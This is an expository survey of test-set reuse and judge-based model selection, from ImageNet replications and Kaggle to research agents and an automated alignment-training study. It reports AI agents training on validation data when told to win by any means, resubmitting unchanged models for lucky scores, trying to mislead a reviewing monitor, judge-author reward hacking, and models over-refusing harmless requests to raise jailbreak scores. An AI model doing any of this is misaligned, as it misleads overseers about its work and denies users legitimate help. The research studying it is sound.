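CIFAR-10 tests how well a model sorts small pictures into ten classes, and ImageNet is a larger test with 1,000 classes of photographs. By 2019, researchers had been tuning models on both for almost ten years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new version of each test, repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They drew pictures from the same sources, limited the ImageNet photographs to a similar period, and matched the mix of subjects within each class. Two graduate students took the place of CIFAR-10's student labellers, and paid crowd workers labelled the ImageNet pictures under the original instructions. The new CIFAR-10 test had 2,000 images and the new ImageNet test had 10,000. The group then ran a decade's worth of published models on both.

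Every model did worse, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop equaled about five years of progress in the field.

| Test | Model | Accuracy on old images | Accuracy on new images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
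| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | Best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Chance can't explain drops of this size, since a test on 10,000 images measures a model's accuracy to within about one point. Either the models had adapted to the old images, or the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing models. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the old images, so if tuning had caused the drops, they should have lost more accuracy than earlier models, but they lost less. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with about 1.7 extra points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

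The group also found direct evidence that the new images differed in difficulty. For each ImageNet image, they recorded the fraction of crowd workers who had picked it as an example of its class. They then built three versions of the test from the same pool, all correctly labelled, that differed in how often workers had picked the images. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for one version, 3.2 points lower for another and 2.1 points higher for the version with the most often picked images. A detail of the labelling procedure therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest post-AlexNet networks they tested.

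Their experiment cannot rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by about the same amount, because the ranking and the trend would look the same either way. Testing for this would take images that the original collectors had set aside and nobody had used. Researchers came closer to having such images with MNIST, a test of handwritten digits, because almost no earlier research had used a batch of "lost digits". *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook that discusses all three replications, concludes that a researcher who wanted to do well on the new tests should have kept improving their results on the old ones.

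### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, runs something close to an ideal experiment on test set reuse. It divides each contest's test items at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants submit answers for all the items without knowing which are which, and they see only their public scores during the contest. The private scores decide the winner. When both parts come from the same source, as they usually do, a gap between the public and private scores can't come from harder images.

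Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), analysed 120 Kaggle contests, focusing on the 34 that measured plain accuracy and had at least 1,000 submissions each. If contestants had overfitted to the public items, public scores would have kept rising while private scores levelled off. In 33 of the 34 contests, the two rose together. In the other, the organizers confirmed that the split between public and private items was not properly random.

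The top submissions might still be overfitted, since their authors had probably adapted most to the public score. Among the top tenth of submissions in the four largest contests, public and private scores matched closely in two contests and differed by about one point in the other two. The public score was the better one in only one of those two. A statistical test found more gaps than chance alone should produce, especially among the top submissions, so some adaptation probably occurred. But one contest had nearly 200,000 test items, enough to make even a trivial gap detectable.

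The contests that had real trouble with test reuse should worry a team with 200 questions. One had a public test of 90 items, and another tested models on brain recordings from seven people. Very small tests are noisier, and contestants can more easily work out which items are public. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that differences between the test and real use may be a bigger problem than reuse, but they left open whether the same holds for contests where models predict a quantity.

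In a Kaggle contest to detect the Higgs boson, the team that led the public ranking finished eighth on the private one. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) attributes the fall to the team's semi-automatic tuning of its settings against the public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) charts the contests with the widest average gaps between public and private results, and *MLE-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents on Kaggle tasks, ranks agents by private results because some submissions had overfitted the public ones. But a fall in rank overstates the harm. When hundreds of contestants have nearly equal scores, small random differences reshuffle them even if nobody has overfitted. In one photo-quality contest, *The Ladder* (2015) recomputed the rankings of 1,785 submissions under a rule that reveals less about each score, and the order hardly changed.

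### Small tests and long searches

Reuse does more damage when the test is small and there are many settings to adjust. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) tuned classifiers on artificial datasets of 64 examples each and estimated the true error from the known process that generated the data. Across 1,000 such datasets, the selection score improved at every step of tuning, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

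They found the same thing on 13 standard datasets. Their classifier compares each new case with known ones. Its simple version has one setting for how fast similarity fades with distance, while its flexible version has a separate setting for each input. The simple version is a special case of the flexible one, so with perfect tuning the flexible version would do at least as well. In practice, the simple version had the lower error on most of the datasets, and the flexible version was clearly better on only one. On a heart-disease dataset with 170 training cases, the flexible version got the better selection score but misclassified 22.8% of new cases, against 16.7% for the simple version. Gaps like this were often as large as the differences between competing learning methods.

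In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed the records of seven large studies to see how often tuning ends with worse settings than it had already selected. Their measure, relative overtuning, is the fraction of a search's best gain in true performance that it has lost by the end. Suppose a search starts with settings that have a true error of 20%, later adopts settings with 15%, and finishes with settings that scored better on the test but have a true error of 16%. It has lost one of the five percentage points it gained, so its relative overtuning is 0.2. A value above 1 means the search ended with worse settings than it started with.

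About 60% of searches showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their gains, but 10% ended worse than they began. These figures leave out the 38.5% of searches in which tuning barely improved true performance, because the fraction of gains lost is unstable when the gain is close to zero. One study showed almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half of the searches and was severe in more than 15%.

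Schneider and colleagues analyzed 14,400 searches from one of the studies and found that longer searches made overtuning more likely, though the effect levelled off. Using more data or averaging the score over several splits of the data made it less likely. Methods that use earlier results to choose the next settings overtuned slightly more often than random search, but their overtuning was less severe. Adapting to feedback is therefore not always worse than ignoring it, perhaps because these methods also smooth out some of the noise.

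Textbooks forbid choosing a model's settings by its test-set score, but the practice is common. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a widely used programming toolkit, checks accuracy on the same images that researchers report results on and keeps the checkpoint that does best. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (October 2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert tried the practice by training 36,000 models on two small image benchmarks and three language tasks. In each run, they tried 30 random combinations of settings and chose the best one twice, once by its score on a separate validation set and once by its score on the test set.

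Choosing settings on the test set raised the test score by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.2 to 2.8 points on the language tasks. In 35 of 40 comparisons, the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs showed no gain, almost always because both methods had picked the same settings. The ranking of the models stayed the same on three benchmarks, and one pair of nearly equal models swapped places on each of the other two. When the group rescored the CIFAR-10 winners on the images that Recht and colleagues had collected, the advantage disappeared, as expected if it came from chance.

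Random search is a weak way to exploit a test, as Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge. They tried 30 combinations per run, and none depended on earlier results. A team that reads its failures and designs the next version around them adapts to the test much more, and so do the many groups that share one benchmark for years.

### Research agents and very short summaries

In June 2026, Bertran and colleagues reported tests of a more adaptive kind of search, in which AI agents do the research. The agents, built on Claude Opus, edited training code, trained a model, received a score on a validation set and decided what to try next, for up to several hundred rounds. In five of the eight tasks, they trained models to predict income from census records, classify artificial gene data, rate the sentiment of sentences, and sort images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the other three, they trained an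 image generator, a language model and a model that predicts which of two replies people prefer. The researchers also scored the models on a holdout set that the agents never saw, to check whether the progress was real. Validation and holdout scores stayed close throughout on all eight tasks.

The group's explanation was that successful strategies can be described briefly. To test this, for each of the 41 times an agent had set a new best score, they had another agent summarize the strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent then received only the summary, some starter code and the training data. It couldn't see the validation data, the first agent's code or any record of the search, so anything it knew about the validation set had to come from the summary.

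Fresh agents given the summaries came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, in 38 of the 41 cases. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and the other was on CIFAR-10. Agents given an empty summary only matched the first agent's earliest attempt, so the summaries contained useful information. In one example, a language-model recipe with about 30 unusual choices still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, but performance collapsed at 8 tokens, when details such as the batch size were lost.

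The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With 100,000 possible tokens, the 2015 formula allows a 32-token strategy to be off by about 20 points on 5,000 items and by almost the whole scale on 200 items. Bertran and colleagues call this bound loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, while the summaries use a small technical vocabulary. The evidence for their explanation is therefore mostly that the copies worked.

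The group also restricted what the agents could learn from the validation set. Instead of a score, an agent received one bit per attempt, showing whether the new model had beaten the best so far. On all eight tasks, these agents did as well as those that saw full scores, or slightly better. For the five classification tasks, the group capped the search at 50 attempts and seven improvements. By the seventh improvement there are about 14 million possible sequences of one-bit answers, or less than 24 bits of information, a small fraction of what one full list of scores can carry. With so few possibilities, a sharper form of the bound limited the possible error to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The actual gaps between validation and holdout were 0 to 1.9 points.

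Bertran and colleagues tested this explanation by deliberately causing overfitting, where it should fail. They told the agents to maximize the validation score by any means and gave them direct access to the validation examples. For some tasks they also shrank the validation set, to as few as 200 images for CIFAR-10, or added wrong labels so that memorization would raise the score. The agents soon began training on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. New agents given summaries of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce any of those 38 checkpoints, and they also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64.

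That is good evidence that the method catches crude cheating. It is weaker evidence that the method catches milder overfitting by a team that sees only scores, because the cheating agents had the examples. The agents might also have seen some of the public validation data during their own training. Bertran and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter, since the agents improved gradually and the copies failed when summaries became too short, but they accept that only newly collected data would settle the question.

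### Why reuse did so little harm

The simplest explanation is that competing models make similar mistakes. Suppose two checkpoints each answer 90% of 10,000 questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, the gap between their scores has a standard error of 0.42 points. If they disagree on only 2% of the questions, the standard error is 0.14 points, so gaps due to chance are typically a third as large. Recht and colleagues noticed that the networks they tested on CIFAR-10 shared many errors, and Fregonara and colleagues cite a 2019 study that proves better guarantees for models with similar predictions.

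Short descriptions limit how many distinct strategies a search could end up with. A 32-token recipe is too short to encode the quirks of thousands of test items. The coarseness of the choices may matter most. If the good options are much better than the bad ones, any reasonable test is enough to identify them, which would explain why one-bit feedback was enough and why selecting on the test set and on the validation set so often led to the same settings. The number of possible answers to each question probably also matters. Schneider and colleagues found more overtuning when models chose between two classes than among many, in line with earlier theory.

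These explanations overlap, and the experiments don't separate them. They also suggest when the protection should weaken. In a mature project, the remaining candidates differ by tenths of a point, so the choices are no longer coarse. A system prompt of several thousand words is not a short description, and it has room for instructions that help on a few particular questions. A judge that compares two answers chooses between only two outcomes, so it lacks the protection that comes from having many classes. A test of 200 questions is much smaller than the 5,000 or more items in Bertran and colleagues' ordinary experiments.

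### Why the record does not cover judge bias

All these studies test whether a score on old items would hold up on new items under the same metric. In nearly all of them, the metric was sound enough that a score that held up meant the model was good at the task. In image classification, for example, "dog" is the right label for a photograph of a dog in both the old and new tests. With an AI judge, the "true average" in the formula includes everything the judge wrongly rewards, so reuse can be harmless by the formula while the product drifts towards whatever the judge scores highly.

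The summary test would miss this drift too. Suppose the support team's judge rewards padding, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did in Lukassen and colleagues' tests, and months of tuning have taught the team to write longer answers. A fresh engineer given only the three-word instruction "Write longer answers" would do so, the judge would score those answers higher on new questions, and the improvement would count as reproduced. This is an inference from how the test works. None of the eight tasks used a language-model judge as its metric, and Bertran and colleagues designed the test to detect fitting to particular items.

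The same reasoning suggests that a judge's broad preferences are among the easiest things for developers to find through repeated scoring. Exploiting a preference for bullet points takes two words and affects almost every answer, while exploiting the judge's mistake on a single question takes many words and doesn't help on other questions. The preference may also move the score enough for a yes-or-no signal to reveal it. Restricting feedback to one bit worked well against noise, but a team would probably still discover this preference within a few rounds.

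The summary test would be useful here with a small change. The fresh engineer could follow the three-word instruction, and both the judge and a group of customers could rate the answers. If the judge's score rose but the customers' ratings did not, the team would have found a bias in the judge.

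## Experiments that search against a judge

Some recent experiments more closely resemble what a team does when it selects models by a judge's score. In each, researchers used an automatic score to choose or modify candidates, then checked the result with human ratings, exact tests or a second judge.

### One choice among four answers

The simplest search is a single choice. Eddie Landesberg measured how well a judge makes it in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, the experiment mentioned earlier in which a judge with a correlation of 0.47 captured 21% of the possible gain. Landesberg took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and four answers to each from two Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the dataset supplied a reference score for each. The share of the possible gain that the judge captures is its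 recovery:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{judge's pick}-\text{random pick}}{\text{best answer}-\text{random pick}}$$

Each term is a reference score averaged over all prompts. GPT-5 found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

Most of the overall correlation came from telling easy prompts from hard ones. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.27.

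Ties made things worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. If four answers have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, the choice is random and the expected reference score is 0.74.

In the Gaussian model of best-of-N selection, recovery equals the correlation among the competing candidates. Landesberg's comparison of five judges on a shared set of 500 prompts fits that rule to within six percentage points:

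| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation among answers to one prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The rule held less closely on 300 prompts from another dataset, where a correlation of 0.63 went with a recovery of 87%. Still, a team can roughly estimate how useful its judge is by measuring the correlation within prompts. The table also shows that the 21% figure comes from one judge on one dataset, and that a newer judge did far better. The reference scores are only proxies for quality, as Landesberg acknowledges, so a judge with the same biases as those scores will look better than it is.

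Easy comparisons hide how poorly a judge separates similar answers. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the set, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67.2%, although it was no better at separating the similar answers. A team that validates its judge on a mix of good and terrible answers could therefore overestimate how well it will rank twelve nearly equal checkpoints. Recalibrating the judges' scores to match the reference scale raised their overall correlation by about 23% on average but barely changed recovery (−0.3 points), because it leaves the answers in the same order.

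Asking the judge to compare two answers directly recovered much of the lost information. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, GPT-5's ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. These figures overstate how well both methods work, because choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. Stronger evidence comes from the 3,662 pairs in which GPT-5 had given equal scores to answers of unequal quality. When it compared those answers directly, it chose the better one 78.5% of the time.

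This advantage disappeared when Landesberg had the judge compare all four answers in pairs. GPT-4.1 mini recovered 12.3% this way and 26.2% by scoring each answer separately, while GPT-5 recovered 68.6% and 79.8%. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, so the exact gaps are unreliable, but the results are a reason to test a judge in the format the team will use. In a trial with 24 prompts and four answers from a single model, GPT-4.1 mini had an overall correlation of 0.70 but recovered only 2.2%.

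Landesberg studied only a single choice by a fixed judge. Nobody had written the answers to score well with GPT-5, so the experiment measures how weak a judge's selection can be even when nobody is exploiting the judge.

### Rewriting an answer until the judge approves

An older experiment used a judge's comments to revise the answers, much as engineers do when they read the reasons for low scores. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used college application essays written by real students. One copy of a model, the judge, scored an essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested improvements. Another copy, the author, rewrote the essay. The two repeated this five times, and no weights changed. Pan and colleagues then paid 23 people with a background in the humanities to rate the drafts against the same rubric. Three people rated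 each draft, and nobody saw two drafts from the same series.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Judge and human scores kept rising together only for grammar and punctuation. For depth of ideas, vividness of detail and the writer's voice, human ratings levelled off after one rewrite or fell in the later rounds.

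Pan and colleagues also asked a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 to score each draft with the same rubric but no record of the conversation. Its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation came mostly from the exchange between author and judge. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones appeared when author and judge were given the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When one was given more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both to misread the rubric in the same way.

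With GPT-4 the gap was smaller, and the human ratings rose in the later rounds. Both models are now several generations old, so the size of the effect is not a guide to current judges. The result with the fresh judge may last longer, because it concerns how the loop is set up. The support team's judge resembles the fresh judge in that it scores each answer without seeing earlier versions. This protects against score inflation that builds up over a conversation, but not against preferences the judge had from the start.

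### Prompts tuned to one judge and scored by another

More recent experiments use prompt optimizers, programs that rewrite a prompt many times and keep the versions that score best. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) tests whether its optimizer's prompts scored well only with the judge that guided the search. That judge, Llama 3.3, had also scored the final prompts on questions from MS MARCO, a question-answering dataset. The researchers sampled ten prompts from their optimizer and ten from a rival, then had judges from other model families rescore the prompts' existing answers against reference answers. Llama 3.3 had given the new optimizer's prompts an average score of 4.68 and the rival's 4.50. The new optimizer's prompts also scored higher under every other judge.

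This is good evidence that the lead did not depend on a quirk of Llama 3.3, but weaker evidence that the prompts improved in a way users would notice. The other judges may share Llama's biases. Both optimizers also optimized prompts against the same judge, so the two sets of prompts could have drifted in the same direction without affecting the gap between them.

The choice of judge also affects how well a tuned prompt transfers to other judges. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026), researchers tuned prompts for answering legal questions against lenient and strict judges. Prompts tuned to a lenient judge transferred better to a strict one than the reverse, and sometimes beat prompts tuned directly to the strict judge. This may be because a strict judge's objections are more particular, so prompts that satisfy them fit that judge more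 narrowly. The researchers advise optimizing against lenient judges, but AI judges supplied all the scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether lawyers would prefer the resulting answers.

Neither experiment showed a judge's score rising while an independent measure did not change. That did happen in a production system, the defect finder described earlier, whose pass rate more than tripled while its precision stayed the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes another production loop, which kept an emptied prompt because the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 when its software replaced unreadable ratings with a default of 3.

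### A judge that beat a small test

A judge can also select better than an exact test, if the test is small. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) studies coding agents that rewrite their own harness, the program that lets a language model edit files, run commands and retry. The search creates a new version of an agent, estimates how good it is, and chooses which version to modify next. Running a version on 50 programming tasks costs about $6, while having a judge read the code of two versions and pick one costs about 4 cents.

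The judge compared each new version with up to ten strong earlier ones, without seeing any tasks or results. A statistical model turned its choices into a ranking, and the search favoured versions that ranked highly with the judge, on the tests, or on both. TerminalBench is a set of 89 tasks that an agent performs at a computer's command line. The search used a fixed sample of 50 of them, and Fu and colleagues then ran the selected agents three times on all 89.

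| Agent | Tasks solved during the search, out of 50 | Average on the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 | 29.2% |
| Judge's first choice | 18 | 36.7% |
| Highest test score in the same search | 19 | 28.1% |
| Highest test score in a search without a judge | 19 | 29.2% |

The two agents with the highest test scores were no better than the starting agent on the full benchmark. Their high scores on the sample were apparently luck, although the search also used stricter time limits. The judge read the code and ignored the scores, so its errors had a different source. It found that the top-scoring agent's main new feature, a step that checks the agent's work, was off by default.

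The conditions favoured the judge. The search lasted at most 30 steps, and exact tests still helped to guide it. The model that wrote the new versions worked from test logs and failure records, not the judge's comments, so it could not directly tailor code to the judge. Each row of the table comes from a single search, so chance could explain part of the gap. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises, the judge-guided search reached 35.1% and three repeats scored between 32.0% and 35.6%, against 29.8% for one search without a judge.

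A weaker judge could still guide the search but was worse at picking the winner. Across 20 fully tested agents, the rankings of GPT-5 and the newer GPT-5.4 had almost the same correlation with true performance, 0.71 and 0.72. But among its own top five, GPT-5 ordered pairs correctly only half the time, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.4 ordered every pair correctly. Landesberg found the same weakness among similar answers. A judge also needs to see enough of each candidate. When Fu and colleagues showed a judge only the successive changes to the code, its ranking had a correlation of 0.40 with true performance, compared with 0.68 when they showed it the complete files.

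### Automated researchers and ten safety faults

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme that automated the whole developer loop. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten faults out of small language models. The faults included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to help with harmful requests) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads).

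Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the earlier results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. Across the ten faults, the agents proposed 1,601 methods. They knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the questions, and the rules barred them from training on benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model. The benchmarks could therefore influence the models only through the agents' choices of which methods to try and keep.

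The score measured how much of the available room for improvement a method used up. On each benchmark, the headroom closed is

$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks, which punishes uneven progress. A method that closed 50%, 50% and 2% of the headroom on three benchmarks would score 17%, although the ordinary average is 34%. A method that left any benchmark at its baseline would score zero.

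AI judges supplied only some of the measurements:

| Measure | Use | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks for each fault | Guided the search | Rules for some, AI judges for others, and grading of whole transcripts |
| Tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following | Rejected methods that damaged general ability | Rules |
| One hidden benchmark for each fault | Checked the leading methods | The same mix as the benchmarks that guided the search |
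| Petri, an audit in which an AI invents scenarios and talks to the model | Final check | An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also played the auditor |

The main results combine benchmarks scored by rules with benchmarks scored by judges, so they do not show whether gains held up less well on the judged ones.

Scores rose on all ten faults. The best methods that Chen and colleagues found closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom on the benchmarks that guided the search. The hidden benchmarks tested the same kind of fault on different material:

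| Fault | Headroom closed | Material in the hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the letter of a goal | 96% | Choices between reward and ethics in text adventures |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | 79% | Agents that use tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | A new family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Cases under a European regulation |
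| Power seeking | 41% | New text-adventure games |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checks of whether summaries match their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Repeated pushback based on false premises |

The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. Chen and colleagues plotted these gains but did not give numbers. Methods also kept their advantage when they were applied to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In the Petri audits, which ran for one, three or five conversation turns, the trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every fault and at almost every length.

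For the audits and the larger models, Chen and colleagues chose, from the leading methods, the one with the best score on the hidden benchmark. As they point out, this makes the hidden score a selection criterion for those tests, which leaves Petri as the measure they did not use for selection. Petri's independence is also limited. Its auditor and judge are the same Claude model, and the research agents were also Claude models, so they may share blind spots. No people rated the trained models' answers.

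General ability declined, but the checks were too coarse to catch it. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but each drop passed the check because it was within the margin of error. Each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a method could usually lose about 11 to 13 points before the check rejected it. The study's revised version describes the methods as "largely preserving" general ability, while the earlier version said "preserving".

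Late gains in the score may have brought little real improvement. For two faults, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions on the leaderboard using Petri, which rates a fault from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 2.5 and the winner scored 2.1. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, the middle method 5.4 and the winner 5.7, though the last two scores are too close to separate. This pattern fits the theory of repeated selection, which predicts that the score keeps rising after most real improvement has stopped. But Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each fault, and they leave open whether the gains flattened.

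In another experiment, an AI judge allowed only unusually novel methods to proceed to training. For sycophancy, the best method under this rule scored higher on the benchmarks than the best method without it, but in the audit it did worse than that method and only slightly better than the untrained model. For power seeking, the two methods' benchmark scores matched, and the novel method was much safer in the audit. The experiment included only one restricted search for each fault, so it isn't clear how often either result would recur.

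### The best of 150, and attempts to get lucky

The winning scores are too high even if no agent cheated. Chen and colleagues warn that each winner is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and that taking the maximum of noisy measurements biases the result upward. On a benchmark with 200 questions and a pass rate near 50%, one model's score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If 150 methods were equally good and their errors were unrelated, the highest score would be about 9 points too high. The real inflation was probably smaller, because similar models make similar mistakes and the target averaged several benchmarks.

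This matters most for the comparison with human researchers. Twenty-eight people with AI safety experience wrote 30 training methods for seven of the faults, and the best agent-made method beat the best human one on all seven. The agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts, while the people contributed at most seven ideas for any fault. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The gains over untrained models in the audits are sounder evidence, because the methods were not selected by Petri score.

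A few agents tried to exploit the noise on purpose. A monitoring system checked the records of all 1,601 methods and flagged 39 for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer that approved methods, with some overlap. One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but no flagged method became a reported result.

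Resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score is easy to recognize as cheating. Submitting a trivially altered model and keeping it if the score goes up is ordinary practice, but the increase can come from the same luck. The monitor counted deliberate attempts to exploit that luck, but it wasn't designed to measure how much of the normal search did so by accident.

### Climbing a single benchmark

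Because the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, a trick that worked on only one of them added little to their score. To test what happens without that protection, Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the headroom on one and −11.9% on the other, where the model did worse than before training.

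They repeated the test on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents each worked against a different benchmark and scored 453 trained models in total. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on the first benchmark, 24.2% on the second and 79.2% on the third. When the researchers ran each team's winner on the three refusal measures it had not seen, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

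Refusing more often was an easy way to raise the score. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that the researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the headroom, while methods that passed closed 28.6%. On another, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. The worst rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests. A team that chose models by the jailbreak score alone would have preferred it to much more useful ones.

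These runs give the clearest controlled case of a score rising without a matching rise on independent measures. The agents had never seen the benchmark's questions but had fitted its way of posing the problem, so new questions from the same benchmark would not have exposed the gap. A judge's preferences could mislead a search in the same way, but the experiment doesn't isolate a judge's role. The models were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each training run took about half an hour. Larger models, longer training and months of engineering could reduce or worsen this kind of fitting.

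### When the audit became the target

Chen and colleagues used Petri as an outside check in their main experiment, but they also ran searches that tried to improve the Petri score directly. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual safety training. It tried more than 50 solutions over about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released version of Claude Opus 4.8 after its full safety training.

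The result shows that an automated search can come close to a production model on this audit with very little data. It is weaker evidence that the two models are almost equally safe, because the 65% is the best score on the same audit used to select the checkpoint. The study reports no separate benchmark or audit for that checkpoint. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only the ten faults they measured, not alignment as a whole.

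In two longer searches, researchers used one judge for both the target and the limits. Twelve agents spent a week improving a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve did the same for a model with 72 billion. Petri rated each submission on ten safety problems, and the agents' score combined the number of problems that improved with the size of the improvements. The researchers rejected any model that, according to the same judge, refused harmless requests significantly more often than the original.

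On the smaller of the two models, the best accepted submission scored 21.6 and the best rejected one scored 48.0. Every submission between them was rejected for refusing too often. The permitted range ended at 1.024 on the judge's refusal scale, which was also the lower end of the winner's confidence interval. On the larger model, the winner's interval began 0.001 below the limit, and all twelve rejected submissions that outscored it had refused too often.

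The refusal limit prevented the worst outcome, but the search used all the tolerance it allowed. A submission failed only when its whole confidence interval lay above the limit, so models that probably refused slightly more than the original could still pass. Any error in the judge's ratings of refusals would also affect which model won. A team that sets such a limit should expect its winner to be close to the limit, and should measure refusals again with a judge or group of people not involved in the search.

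## Evidence from public leaderboards

A single research group controlled each of those experiments, and most of the searches lasted hours or days. Public leaderboards, which rank many developers' models by a shared score, show selection over years and with commercial stakes. The best documented is Chatbot Arena, the comparison site that supplied Landesberg's prompts. A crowd of people does the judging there, so its history can show how selection by a score works and how developers fit a product to a judge, but not what AI judges prefer. Evidence about AI judges comes from other leaderboards, which language models scored.

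### How votes become ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena writes a prompt and sees answers from two models chosen by the site, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can vote for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards. The research organization LMSYS launched the site in 2023, and the site's operators later took the name LMArena.

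The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks chess and video game players. Each model $i$ has a strength $\theta_i$, and the chance that it beats model $j$ is

$$\Pr(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i+\theta_j}$$

The site finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, so a win against a strong opponent counts for more than a win against a weak one. Two models that never met can still be compared through the opponents they share. The site publishes each model's strength $\theta_i$ as a score of $1000+400\log_{10}\theta_i$. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51%. After 3,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, a model's score has a standard error of about 6.3 points.

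### Testing many variants before release

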